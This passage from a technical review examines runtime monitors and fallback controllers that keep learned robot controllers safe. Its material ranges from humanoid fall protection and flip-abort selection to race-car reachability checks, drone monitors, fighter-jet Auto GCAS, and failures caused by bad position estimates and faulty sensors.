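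When a humanoid can't stay upright, controlling how it falls can still protect expensive parts. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fall predictor with a controller that protects the robot on the way down. The predictor is a recurrent network, which carries memory from one reading to the next. It has one layer of 64 hidden units, or roughly 25,000 weights, and runs in under 0.5 milliseconds on the robot. Its inputs are the robot's tilt and rotation rate and the position and speed of each joint, so it needs neither a camera nor an estimate of the robot's position.

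Meng and colleagues trained their fall predictor on 81,920 simulated falls caused by pushes, slips, trips, delays and faulty sensors. They labeled the first two-thirds of each run as safe and the last 200 milliseconds before impact as falling. They left out the part in between, where nobody can say exactly when the fall became unavoidable. The predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average, with a false-alarm rate of 0.06%.

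That rate is the share of stable states that the predictor misjudged, not the share of walks it interrupted. At 50 checks a second, it would mean about 108 false alarms an hour. Ordinary walking should cause fewer than the heavily disturbed test runs did. The alarms would probably come in clusters, but one cluster is enough to bring a healthy robot to the ground. Meng and colleagues report no false alarms when they pushed a real G1 gently, but they don't give the number of pushes or the hours of walking.

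The protective controller did well in over 5,000 simulated falls. The table gives the average peak loads:

| Response to the fall | Joint torque | Contact force | Falls in which the head or hands hit something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the walking controller on | 613 N·m | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Damp the joints | 304 N·m | 3,138 N | 56% |
| SafeFall's protective controller | 132 N·m | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

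The paper's headline reductions of 78.4% in torque and 68.3% in contact force are relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, a more realistic alternative, the reductions are about 57% and 59%.

On the real robot, the team measured impulse, which is force added up over time, and found it 22.1% lower with the protective controller than with damping. A long, gentle impact can have the same impulse as a short, violent one, so we can't tell from this result whether peak force also fell, as it did in simulation. The protective controller also works only on flat or nearly flat ground, although stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage.

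### Continue, abort or fall

A robot may be unable to finish a flip but still able to land on its feet. A monitor that chooses only between continuing and falling would leave out this option. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore train three controllers in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*: one performs the flip, one abandons it and tries to land upright, and one lets the robot fall while protecting its head and hands. They call the design viability-aware policy selection (VAPS).

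The viability of a controller is the probability that nothing except the feet will touch the ground during the next second if that controller runs. One small recurrent network estimates this for the flip controller (V_flip) and another for the abort controller (V_abort). The robot applies the following rule 50 times a second:

- If V_flip is above 0.2, continue the flip.
- If V_flip is 0.2 or less and V_abort is above 0.87, abort and try to land upright.
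- Otherwise, fall protectively.

The robot can move down this list but not back up until the maneuver is over. If an abort starts to fail, the robot can switch to the protective fall.

The first threshold is low because Ju and colleagues allowed false alarms in at most 1% of stable episodes, where each episode is a whole flip. This is a stricter way of counting than SafeFall's, because a 1.5-second flip involves 75 checks, and independent errors at 0.06% per check would interrupt about 4% of such flips. Ju and colleagues also retrained SafeFall-style predictors on their own data with the same 1% limit. Those predictors caught 79 to 86% of falls, with 0.21 to 0.32 seconds of warning, while the VAPS predictor caught 92%, with 0.42 seconds of warning.

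#### Results in simulation

The main test was a front flip by a simulated G1 under random disturbances. The table also includes versions with only one fallback, as well as two networks that Ju and colleagues trained to each do everything alone.

| Controller | Flips completed | Falls | Head contact | Hand contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip controller alone | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% | 36.6% |
| Flip and abort | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
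| Flip and protective fall | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| VAPS with all three | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Single network, reinforcement learning | 61.9% | 37.9% | 24.0% | 36.1% |
| Single network imitating ideal choices | 56.3% | 42.3% | 10.1% | 39.7% |

VAPS cut head contact from 27.7% to 1.6% of attempts but lowered the flip completion rate by 2.5 percentage points. That is about 4% of the flips that would have succeeded without it, which exceeds the 1% limit, although that limit applied to a different set of episodes.

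Adding the protective fall to the abort controller prevented between three and four head contacts per 100 attempts but caused about 19 more falls. With a threshold of 0.87, the robot often gives up on landings that the abort controller would have managed. This trade-off makes sense if the head carries fragile cameras, because falls after a failed abort were violent. Among runs that ended in a fall, the average peak force on the head was 1,076 newtons with the abort controller alone and 29 with VAPS. For a robot with a sturdier head, a lower threshold might be better.

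A second simulated robot, the LimX Oli, performed a side flip. VAPS reduced head contact from 15.5% to 1.1% and falls from 19.3% to 9.1%, while completed flips decreased from 80.7% to 79.2%.

#### Could one network do all of this?

Three controllers, two predictors and a switching rule are a lot to maintain, so Ju and colleagues tried to replace them. They first added penalties for damage to the flip controller's reward and let it keep training through its falls. This reduced head contact by less than four percentage points. They then trained networks to imitate an ideal selector, which tried each controller from the same simulated state and chose one that worked. With the network that protected the head best, the robot still hit its head in 10.1% of attempts. Giving the networks a memory of earlier readings didn't close the gap.

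The imitating networks had partly learned how to fall, but not when to start. VAPS can also match the flip controller's 62% success rate if its threshold is much lower, and the head then makes contact in 4.6% of attempts. These comparisons cover one movement and the training methods the team tried, so a better single network may be possible. A separate switch also lets an engineer change one threshold without retraining anything.

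The switch also makes it easier to try out a new flip controller. Ju and colleagues trained another one from scratch and ran VAPS with 16 versions saved during training, the earliest of them far from competent. They report that VAPS protected the head without reducing any version's success rate. Only the flip controller's predictor needed retraining. The abort controller could stay the same, although a very different flip might put the robot in positions that the abort controller had never practiced.

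#### On the real robot

In the hardware trials, a LimX Oli attempted 13 side flips. The predictor raised an alarm in all five failures and none of the eight successes. With only eight successes, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. When the team triggered the fallbacks by hand, the abort controller landed the robot on its feet in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective fall kept the head and hands safe in 12 of 16.

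For the test of the full system, the team raised the first threshold to 0.3 so that the robot would switch more often. The controller that ended up in charge achieved its aim in 15 of 18 trials:

| Sequence | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Flip completed | 2 of 2 |
| Flip, then abort | 9 of 10 |
| Flip, then abort, then protective fall | 3 of 4 |
| Flip, then protective fall | 1 of 2 |

The flip controller and both predictors together took 0.29 milliseconds on one CPU core, or 1.45% of the control cycle, so computing time hardly limits the monitor for this kind of failure.

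### What a learned fallback does to the guarantee

Nobody has computed a recoverable set for these humanoids, so the original Simplex proof doesn't cover them. Their fallbacks are neural networks, and other networks estimate when those fallbacks will work. An abort that succeeds in 17 of 19 trials is very useful when the robot would otherwise break, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

The fallback and its monitor also tend to make the same mistakes. Both learn in simulation, so if the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the fallback may slip while the monitor still predicts success.

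Hobbs and colleagues describe one school of thought that requires engineers to verify the fallback and another that makes no assumptions about it. The black-box version of Simplex belongs to the second, because its monitor checks every escape plan before relying on it. On a humanoid, this check would require an accurate model of every footfall and a computer fast enough to trace the plan. Sun and colleagues consider the exact calculation intractable.

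A statistical guarantee is more realistic. Long and colleagues used a form of conformal prediction to choose thresholds that should approve at most 5% of the stops that would fail. On new simulated runs, the thresholds approved 4.1% of the stops that would fail and 91.3% of those that would succeed. A very small network of the kind Cao and colleagues trained could also serve as a fallback, with a tested failure rate instead of a proof. In both cases, the figure holds only for conditions like those in the test.

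### Why switching back is difficult

In the original Simplex design, a learned controller that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed off until a person turned it on again. This is safe, but the robot has to finish its task under the fallback or leave it unfinished.

If the learned controller resumes automatically, the robot can switch rapidly between it and the fallback. Suppose the fallback takes over whenever a rover comes within 1 metre of a wall, and the learned controller resumes as soon as the distance exceeds 1 metre. The fallback backs the rover up to 1.01 metres, the learned controller drives it forward to 0.99, and the cycle repeats. The rover never hits the wall, but it makes no progress and wears out its motors. Jäger and colleagues point out that safety filters can cause similar chattering when a constraint keeps switching on and off near the boundary.

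Switching can also make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Take a robot with two errors, p and q, such as its distance from a path and its heading error in suitable units. In each step, controller A changes p to 0.5p + 2q and q to 0.5q. Controller B does the reverse, changing p to 0.5p and q to 2p + 0.5q. Either one alone eventually brings both errors to zero, but alternating them has the opposite effect:

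| Step | A alone: p, q | A and B in turn: p, q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| 2 | 2, 0.25 | 1, 4.25 |
| 3 | 1.5, 0.13 | 9, 2.13 |
| 4 | 1, 0.06 | 4.5, 19.06 |

Controller A increases p for a while before reducing it. If controller B takes over while p is increasing, it turns the large p into an even larger q. When A takes over again, it turns that q into an even larger p.

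One remedy is a minimum dwell time, which is how long a controller must run before the next switch. If A and B each run for five steps, the errors have time to settle, and after ten steps q is down to 0.39 and p to 0.02. Another is to use separate thresholds for leaving the learned controller and returning to it, as Nesti and colleagues did with their pendulum, so that the robot has to be well inside the safe region before the learned controller resumes.

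A Simplex monitor with a correct recoverable set already keeps the errors within the safety limit, because its proof holds for any pattern of switching. The remedies mainly protect performance, but they also add some safety margin when the recoverable set is only an estimate.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' commands and shifting the weights gradually to avoid sudden changes, whereas ordinary Simplex gives one controller all the weight. But blending can cause a collision. If the learned controller steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture drives the robot straight into it.

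### How long should the fallback stay in charge?

A dwell time based on the worst case can cancel out most of the benefit of the learned controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, studied a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. The fallback steered towards a point one metre ahead at no more than 0.5 m/s. The team simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, and counted the robot as settled once it had stayed within 10 centimetres of the path for 1.5 seconds. They set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the slowest recovery from inside the safe region.

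They then simulated a track with sharp corners, using one fully trained network and one whose training they had cut short:

| Controller | Farthest from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained network alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |

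Simplex kept both networks within the limit, but the robot was barely faster than with the fallback alone. At 0.5 m/s, it covered about 6 metres during the dwell time, most of the way to the next corner on a track with straights of 7.5 or 10 metres. On a gently curving track, the fully trained network hardly ever needed the fallback and lost almost no speed.

The 0.94-metre deviation came within 6 centimetres of the one-metre limit. It also exceeded the 0.68-metre maximum that the team's simulations had predicted once the fallback took over. The random paths in those simulations had not included corners this sharp.

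In their 2026 design, Jäger and colleagues replaced the fixed wait with a test of the robot's state. The learned controller resumes when x′Px, the ellipsoid index described earlier, falls below a threshold. In three runs on a real outdoor track, with a network trained to imitate a human driver, the fallback took control three times, not counting activations at the start and end of the track. It never kept control for more than about a second. The robot and the fallbacks differed from those used in 2025, so the new return rule doesn't account for all of the improvement.

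They argue that no dwell time is necessary inside the ellipsoid because the index is a common measure of stability there. The argument is incomplete because nothing forces the learned controller to reduce the index. If the learned controller keeps making the same mistake, the monitor will keep the robot safe, but control may switch back and forth between the learned controller and the fallback indefinitely.

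### Retraining before the network returns

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) try to keep the network from repeating its mistake by retraining it while the fallback drives. In this "shadow mode", the network keeps proposing commands, but the robot doesn't carry them out. A simulation predicts where each command would have led, and reinforcement learning updates the network, with a large penalty for any command the monitor would have rejected. Phan and colleagues don't use the fallback's commands as training examples, because the network might learn to imitate the fallback's cautious driving.

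One proposal gives two rules for returning control to the learned controller. The first simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control if the monitor would not have to intervene. The second requires a minimum distance from the switching boundary, and was used for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres, and the learned controller resumes only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. A rover that stood still would never reach that distance, so after stopping, the fallback turns it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives on until one of the two conditions applies.

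The rover started from 10,000 random positions among 12 fixed obstacles, and the fallback took over in 456 runs. This gave the network about 71,000 updates. The team then tested the original and retrained networks without a fallback from the same 1,000 starting positions. The retrained network proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. Even three million further samples of ordinary training helped less, probably because they weren't concentrated on the situations that had caused trouble. All these runs used the same obstacles, so they don't show how much retraining would help elsewhere.

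The other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can only switch off the pump, because nothing can remove insulin already delivered. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In 1,000 separate tests without a fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did. The retrained network's average score was 2.9 times the original's, but much of the gain came from longer runs, since a run ended once the state became unrecoverable. The score per time step rose by about a quarter.

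A small flight controller may not have the computing power to retrain the network on board, but another computer could do it while the fallback is running. A monitor that checks commands against the recoverable set can stay the same after retraining, but one that has learned to predict a particular network's failures may need retraining too, as SafeFall's predictor did when Meng and colleagues changed the walking controller.

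## How well does fallback switching work in trials and in service?

The most direct way to test whether a monitor helps is to run the same controller in the same conditions with and without it. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues did this in simulation with the F1/10, an open-source race car one-tenth the size of a real one (*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, 2022).

### A model race car with and without the monitor

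The car switched between three controllers. The first was a camera network with about 1.6 million weights that had learned to steer by imitating a conventional path follower on an empty track. The second was the path follower itself, which keeps to the middle of the track even if something is in the way. The third was a conventional gap follower, which steers toward the widest opening it can find.

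The monitor used the box-based reachability algorithm of Bak and colleagues. Twenty times a second, it did the following:

1. It took the controller's command and assumed that the car would hold it for one second.
2. It spent up to 25 milliseconds enclosing the positions the car could reach in a series of boxes.
3. It did the same for the other cars, assuming that they would keep their speed and direction.
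4. If the car's boxes touched a wall, an obstacle or another car's boxes, the fallback took over.
5. The main controller resumed after proposing safe commands for 1.5 seconds in a row.

The fallback was a slower gap follower that never exceeded 0.3 m/s and stopped when an obstacle came within half a metre. Nobody had verified it. A full Simplex monitor would check whether the fallback could still avoid a crash from where the car was heading, but this monitor didn't. The Simplex proof therefore doesn't cover this design, which is supported only by its results.

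Musau and colleagues varied the speed from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, the number of cars, and whether the track had obstacles. They tested each of the 36 combinations in five one-minute runs without the monitor and five with it.

| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
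| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| All three | 81 of 180 | 22 of 180 |

Runs of the same combination tended to end the same way, so the 180 runs are weaker evidence than 180 independent runs would be. The improvement is still large if we count combinations instead, since collisions occurred in 23 of the 36 combinations without the monitor and in 7 with it.

The gap follower collided more often with the monitor than without it. All ten collisions with the monitor running happened at 0.5 m/s with the smaller number of cars, where it had none in ten runs without the monitor. That difference is unlikely to be chance, so something in the monitor or the fallback was probably causing the crashes. Musau and colleagues write that collisions fell with this controller too, but their figures show a rise, which they don't explain.

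The camera network's 12 remaining collisions also happened in runs with the smaller number of cars, and they increased with speed, from 1 in ten runs at 0.5 m/s to 4 at 1.0 m/s and 7 at 1.5 m/s. One likely reason is that the monitor checked only one second ahead. When Musau and colleagues had it check much further ahead, the collisions stopped, but the fallback drove far more of the time.

In the same table, the gap follower without a monitor collided in 6 of 60 runs, half as many as the camera network with a monitor. For this task, replacing the network with a conventional controller like the gap follower would have been safer than monitoring it. Musau and colleagues don't report the fallback's results when it drove the whole time, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from switching at the right moment and how much from driving slowly.

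#### The cost of an uncertain model

A monitor that allows for errors in its model of the car has to draw larger boxes, which touch obstacles more often. Musau and colleagues measured this effect in a study of more than 6,000 one-minute simulations. The table gives the share of time the camera network stayed in control. The simulator supplied the car's exact position in one set of runs, and the car estimated it from its sensors in the other.

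| Error allowed for in the car's motion constants | Network in control, exact position | Network in control, estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 77% |
| 10% | 80% | 73% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

Allowing for a 10% error had little effect. As the allowance grew beyond that, the network's share of control over the car fell quickly, especially when the car's position was also uncertain. Carefully measuring how the car accelerates and steers may therefore improve performance more than a better network would.

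### Four learned controllers and a real track

In an earlier study of the same car, *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested four learned controllers. The first was the camera network. The second was a network of 4,685 weights that steered from nine lidar distances and had also learned by imitation. The third had the same design as the second but learned by reinforcement, with a reward for fast laps. The fourth was a linear controller that multiplied 271 lidar distances by learned weights.

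Of 1,440 simulated runs with the monitor, each lasting up to a minute, 93 (6.5%) had a collision. More than half of these (53) were at 1.5 m/s with the two networks trained by imitation. There were no runs without the monitor, so the collision rate doesn't show how many crashes the monitor prevented.

The share of time under the learned controller varied enormously, even on a track without obstacles:

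| Learned controller | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 94% | 79% | 53% |
| Small lidar network, imitation | 99% | 95% | 44% |
| Small lidar network, reinforcement | 50% | 11% | 9% |
| Linear controller | 69% | 50% | 31% |

All four had trained at 1.0 m/s. At that speed, the small imitation network kept control for longer than the camera network, which has 340 times as many weights. The network trained for fast laps took corners so aggressively that the fallback did almost 90% of the driving. When a monitor intervenes this often, a good safety record is mostly due to the fallback.

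The same problem affects the tests on the real car. Musau and colleagues ran it 80 times on a track in their laboratory, at 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, and it never hit a wall. But the track was less than a metre wide for most of its length and had no obstacles or other cars. The learned controllers drove only 9 to 26% of the time, depending on the controller and settings. If every run lasted the full minute, they were in control for about 13 of the 80 minutes. Even without these limitations, 80 runs with no collisions would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3.7% per run, at 95% confidence.

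The tests on the real car provide useful evidence about computing time because the monitor ran on the car's NVIDIA Jetson TX2, an older and much weaker module than the Jetson Thor. Each check was allowed 25 milliseconds. Checks took about 10 milliseconds on average, and fewer than 0.1% exceeded this limit. The longest check in a run averaged 24 to 32 milliseconds, depending on the controller and speed, which is within the 50-millisecond control period.

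Cutting the computing time allowance to 10 milliseconds reduced the learned controller's share of the driving only slightly, from about 18% to 16% averaged over the four controllers and two speeds. That difference is well within the variation between runs. More deadlines were missed, at 0.5 to 1.7%. The extra computing time helped little on this track because the walls were so close that a more precise calculation could seldom have shown the command to be safe.

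The camera network used too much of the Jetson's capacity, so the team moved all the learned controllers to another computer. The timings therefore don't show how the monitor would perform if it shared a chip with a large network.

### A drone on patrol

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming language for building Simplex systems and uses it for a drone that patrols a small city. A SOTER program can contain several monitors, each with its own fallback. The drone had separate monitors for its route planner, its battery and the controller that flies it between waypoints.

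The F1/10's monitor predicts what will happen if the car carries out a particular command. SOTER's ignores the command and assumes the worst. If Δ is the time between checks, the rule is:

- Switch to the fallback if any possible command could take the drone out of the safe region within 2Δ.
- Return control once the drone is back in a smaller region, from which no command could do so.

The monitor looks ahead by 2Δ so the fallback can act at least once before the drone can leave the safe region. Because the rule doesn't depend on the command, engineers can compute both regions in advance for a known map. But a slow monitor needs wide margins around every obstacle.

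The battery monitor applies the same idea to charge. If landing from the drone's maximum height takes 10% of a full charge and no command can use more than 1% in 2Δ, the fallback must land the drone when the charge drops below 11%. In SOTER, the main controller may resume only when the battery is above 85%.

In one simulated test, the drone flew between four points. PX4's own controller took 10 seconds on average but could overshoot and hit obstacles. The fallback took 24 seconds. With the monitor switching between them, the drone took 14 seconds, keeping most of the PX4 controller's speed advantage.

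Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of patrols, in which the drone covered about 1,500 kilometres. The main controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time, and the fallbacks took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash the monitor had signalled the switch, but the computer didn't run the fallback soon enough.

Between a quarter and a third of the emergencies ended in a crash, depending on whether the 109 takeovers include the crashes, which is unclear. This is a poor record for a design with a safety proof, but the proof assumes that each program runs on schedule, which the simulation's ordinary operating system didn't ensure. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes but had not yet tried one.

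The simulated city was also easy, with stationary obstacles at known positions, no wind, and a position estimate that the design treats as trustworthy. Desai and colleagues also tested the software on a real 3DR Iris drone, but they don't give the number of flights, takeovers or crashes. They tried a learned controller on a figure-eight course, but the controller guarded in the timed test was PX4's conventional one.

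The table brings the trials together. A cell is empty where the researchers gave no figure.

| Trial | Runs with the monitor | Collisions with the monitor | Collisions without it | Time under the main controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1/10 simulation, three controllers | 180 | 22 | 81 of 180 | |
| F1/10 simulation, four learned controllers | 1,440 | 93 | | 9 to 99% |
| F1/10 on a real track | 80 | 0 | | 9 to 26% |
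| SOTER simulation | 104 hours | 34 | | Over 96% |

The real track has the best collision record and the least driving by learned controllers, while SOTER left its main controllers in charge almost all the time and crashed often. Neither column means much without the other. Trials on real robots are small, both here and elsewhere. The full VAPS system, for example, had 18 trials on a humanoid, and only a handful of runs tested the monitor on Nesti and colleagues' rover.

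### Automatic pull-ups on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a much longer record. US Air Force F-16s have used it since late 2014, and the F-35 began to receive it in 2019. It backs up a human pilot rather than a neural network, but otherwise works much like Simplex, with an automatic escape maneuver as the fallback.

The escape is the roll and pull-up mentioned earlier, which Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes as a 5 g pull. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* says the system relies on GPS and a stored terrain map. The onboard computer scans the ground around the aircraft and along its projected path, and starts the recovery at the last instant that still avoids a collision.

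A simplified calculation shows what "the last instant" means. If an aircraft dives at speed v and angle θ, and pulls up at n times the force of gravity without changing speed, the height it loses before leveling out is

h = (v²/g) · ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 m/s in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull takes about 210 metres. If rolling upright and building up to 5 g takes another second, the aircraft loses a further 125 metres. The escape therefore has to start about 335 metres above the ground, or 2.7 seconds before impact. This is the stopping-distance calculation again, with a pull-up in place of brakes.

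#### Avoiding needless interventions

Fighter pilots often fly low and dive toward the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up five seconds before impact would interrupt many maneuvers that the pilot had under control. Auto GCAS waits until the last instant, when a normal recovery is nearly impossible, which leaves the pilot almost all of the usable airspace. The pilot can also override it.

Because the system triggers late, the escape has to work nearly every time. According to Air Combat Command, the development tests recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of the ones in service, the true failure rate would be below about 0.2%, at 95% confidence. But the tests averaged 16 pull-ups per flight, so pilots must have provoked most of them deliberately. Such tests show that the escape works once it starts, but not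 how often the system would interrupt a pilot who didn't need help.

#### Counting the aircraft saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Neither source dates its count, and Lockheed Martin's page still describes installations due in 2019 and 2020 as plans, so both figures may be several years old.

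Some of the saves are hard to dispute. In one, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a high-speed turn or similar maneuver. The F-16 was heading for the ground when the system rolled it level and began to pull up, and the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery. When a pilot is conscious but disoriented, experts can disagree about whether they would have recovered unaided. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) describes three activations on F-22s between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin counted one as a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three.

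A count of saves also leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that 75% of fatal F-16 accidents involve a pilot flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Twelve saves can't confirm that estimate. The success rate would be 12 out of 12 if equipped aircraft had no such crashes, but 12 out of 16 if they had four.

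The ideal comparison would be with similar aircraft that don't have the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* cites Air Force Safety Center figures showing that the system is installed on all active F-22s, nearly all Air Force F-35As and about two-thirds of F-16s. The remaining F-16s could serve as a comparison group, but that would require crash counts and flight hours for both groups, and adjusting for differences in their age and missions.

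Air forces evidently find the record convincing. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), Israel is about to install Auto GCAS on its F-16s. Good evidence shows that the system has saved lives, but that evidence can't be used to calculate how often it misses failures or raises false alarms.

#### What carries over to a learned controller

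The calculation of when to pull up doesn't depend on who or what is flying, so engineers could use the same kind of check for a learned controller, with a single escape maneuver that they have tested many times. Such checks have worked for years on aircraft in service, with real sensors and imperfect maps.

The intervention rate in piloted aircraft doesn't predict the rate for learned controllers. Trained pilots try to stay away from the ground and seldom reach the point where the system must act. A learned controller may come close to the limit on every lap, as the F1/10's fastest network did, and each takeover is another chance for the fallback to fail. If the fallback works 99.8% of the time, a pilot who needs it once in a career faces little risk, but a drone that needs it once an hour would crash about every 500 hours.

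Returning control to a network also differs from returning it to a pilot. A pilot who regains consciousness after an automatic pull-up understands what nearly happened and will probably not repeat it, but a network that receives the same sensor readings may dive again. The network also shouldn't be able to override the monitor, as a pilot can, because the design assumes that its commands may be wrong.

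For delivery drones, warehouse robots and humanoids, a count of prevented accidents would have the same gaps as the count for Auto GCAS. A more useful record would include the operating hours, every intervention, and every accident that the monitor failed to prevent. Operators could also replay each intervention in simulation from just before the switch, keeping the learned controller active. If 80 of 100 replays ended safely, about 80% of those interventions were probably unnecessary, provided the simulator was accurate enough to predict what the robot would have done.

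## How do monitors and fallbacks fail?

A robot can crash even when its safety proof is correct, because the proof's assumptions about the robot and its surroundings may be false. A monitor on a shared chip may finish too late, a safety filter may find no command that satisfies its constraints, and a failure detector may do little better than chance on unfamiliar tasks. A bad position estimate, a faulty sensor or a fallback that makes things worse can also cause failures. Attacks can break the same assumptions, so monitors need protection from tampering as well as from faults.

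Accident reports rarely describe a vehicle's software in enough detail to tell whether it had a separate monitor. Some of the accidents below therefore show how an assumption can fail, but not how a particular Simplex design failed.

### A wrong position estimate

A filter that brakes at the right distance from a drone's estimated position can still let it hit a wall if the estimate is wrong. Agrawal and Panagou demonstrated this with a Crazyflie drone in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (2022). The drone had to fly a figure of eight without hitting a physical barrier. A linear controller proposed accelerations, and a control barrier filter changed them when necessary.

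The standard filter treated the estimated state as exact. The drone slowed as it approached the barrier but still crashed into it, even though motion-capture cameras helped track its position. A redesigned filter kept the drone clear of the barrier.

The redesigned filter looks for a command that is safe in every state the drone might be in. Suppose a rule limits the drone's speed towards a barrier, in metres per second, to twice its distance in metres. At an estimated distance of 0.5 metres, the limit would be 1 m/s. If that estimate could be wrong by 0.1 metres, the drone might be only 0.4 metres away, where the limit is 0.8 m/s. If the speed estimate could also be wrong by 0.2 m/s, the filter has to keep the estimated speed at or below 0.6 m/s.

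This takes little extra computation. The filter still solves one quadratic program, with twice as many variables as commands. For acceleration in three directions, the program has six variables and seven constraints.

The flights don't show how much of the improvement came from handling estimation error, because the new filter also allowed for disturbances such as air currents. But in a simulation with no disturbances, the standard filter still broke its limit because its initial estimate was wrong. Agrawal and Panagou don't report repeated flights. Their guarantee also holds only while the true state lies inside an assumed set, and the set they used on the real drone should contain the true state 99.8% of the time.

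A better estimator can reduce the need for a margin. Agrawal and Panagou prove that the ordinary inequality is enough if the drone starts far enough from the boundary and the estimator corrects its errors faster than the drone is allowed to approach the boundary.

### A sensor shared with the controller

A safety margin doesn't help when a sensor's error is larger than the margin allows for. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones cut power to their propellers four minutes apart at a test range in Oregon. One was 217 feet (66 metres) up and the other 183 feet, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg investigation.

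The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, blamed an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", as quoted in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ (2025) quotes an NTSB statement that the drones had wrongly registered a touchdown.

It is less clear whether rain played a part. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the drones' lidar sensors more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

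The claim about a missing backup sensor comes from three unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, not from the NTSB's published finding. They said the previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs that the ground pushed in on landing. One said the MK27 confirmed a landing when two of its three sensors agreed. If so, two working prongs would have outvoted a faulty lidar at 66 metres. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume the old system would have prevented the crashes. It also said the MK30 now combines several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident.

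A monitor that used the same altitude reading would also have classified the drone as landed. An independent sensor is the most direct remedy, but a simple rule can catch some of these errors without one. Falling 66 metres takes at least 3.7 seconds, so a reading that drops from 66 metres to zero faster than that must be wrong. The monitor needs only a stored altitude and a clock to check this, but it would miss an error that grew slowly.

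Engineers can also require stronger evidence for actions that the robot can't undo. A drone that stops its motors at 66 metres crashes, while running them for a few extra seconds on the ground just wastes some battery.

### A model that no longer fits the robot

Payload, wind and wear all change how a robot moves. The drone in the earlier stopping-distance example brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 8 metres to stop from 8 m/s. If a parcel makes it 25% heavier and its motors can supply only the same braking force, it brakes at 3.2 m/s² and needs 10 metres. A wind that pushes it forward at another 0.7 m/s² increases the distance to 12.8 metres. A parcel makes less difference to a heavy drone. The MK30 has a maximum weight of 82 pounds and carries up to 5 pounds, so its heaviest parcel adds only about 6%.

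Jäger and colleagues tested a sidewalk robot that broke its limit because its model left out wheel slip and delays. The robot stayed within the limit once the monitor looked further ahead.

Another remedy is to include a bound on disturbances in the filter. Agrawal and Panagou use a version of the barrier inequality that can be written as

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ κ(h(x)) · D

where D is the fastest that any allowed disturbance could reduce h in the current state. The factor κ is 1 at the boundary and can shrink as the robot moves away from it. One choice is κ = 2/(1 + eʰ), which applies the full allowance when h is 0 but only about 24% of it when h is 2. The filter is therefore most cautious near the limit, where a disturbance matters most.

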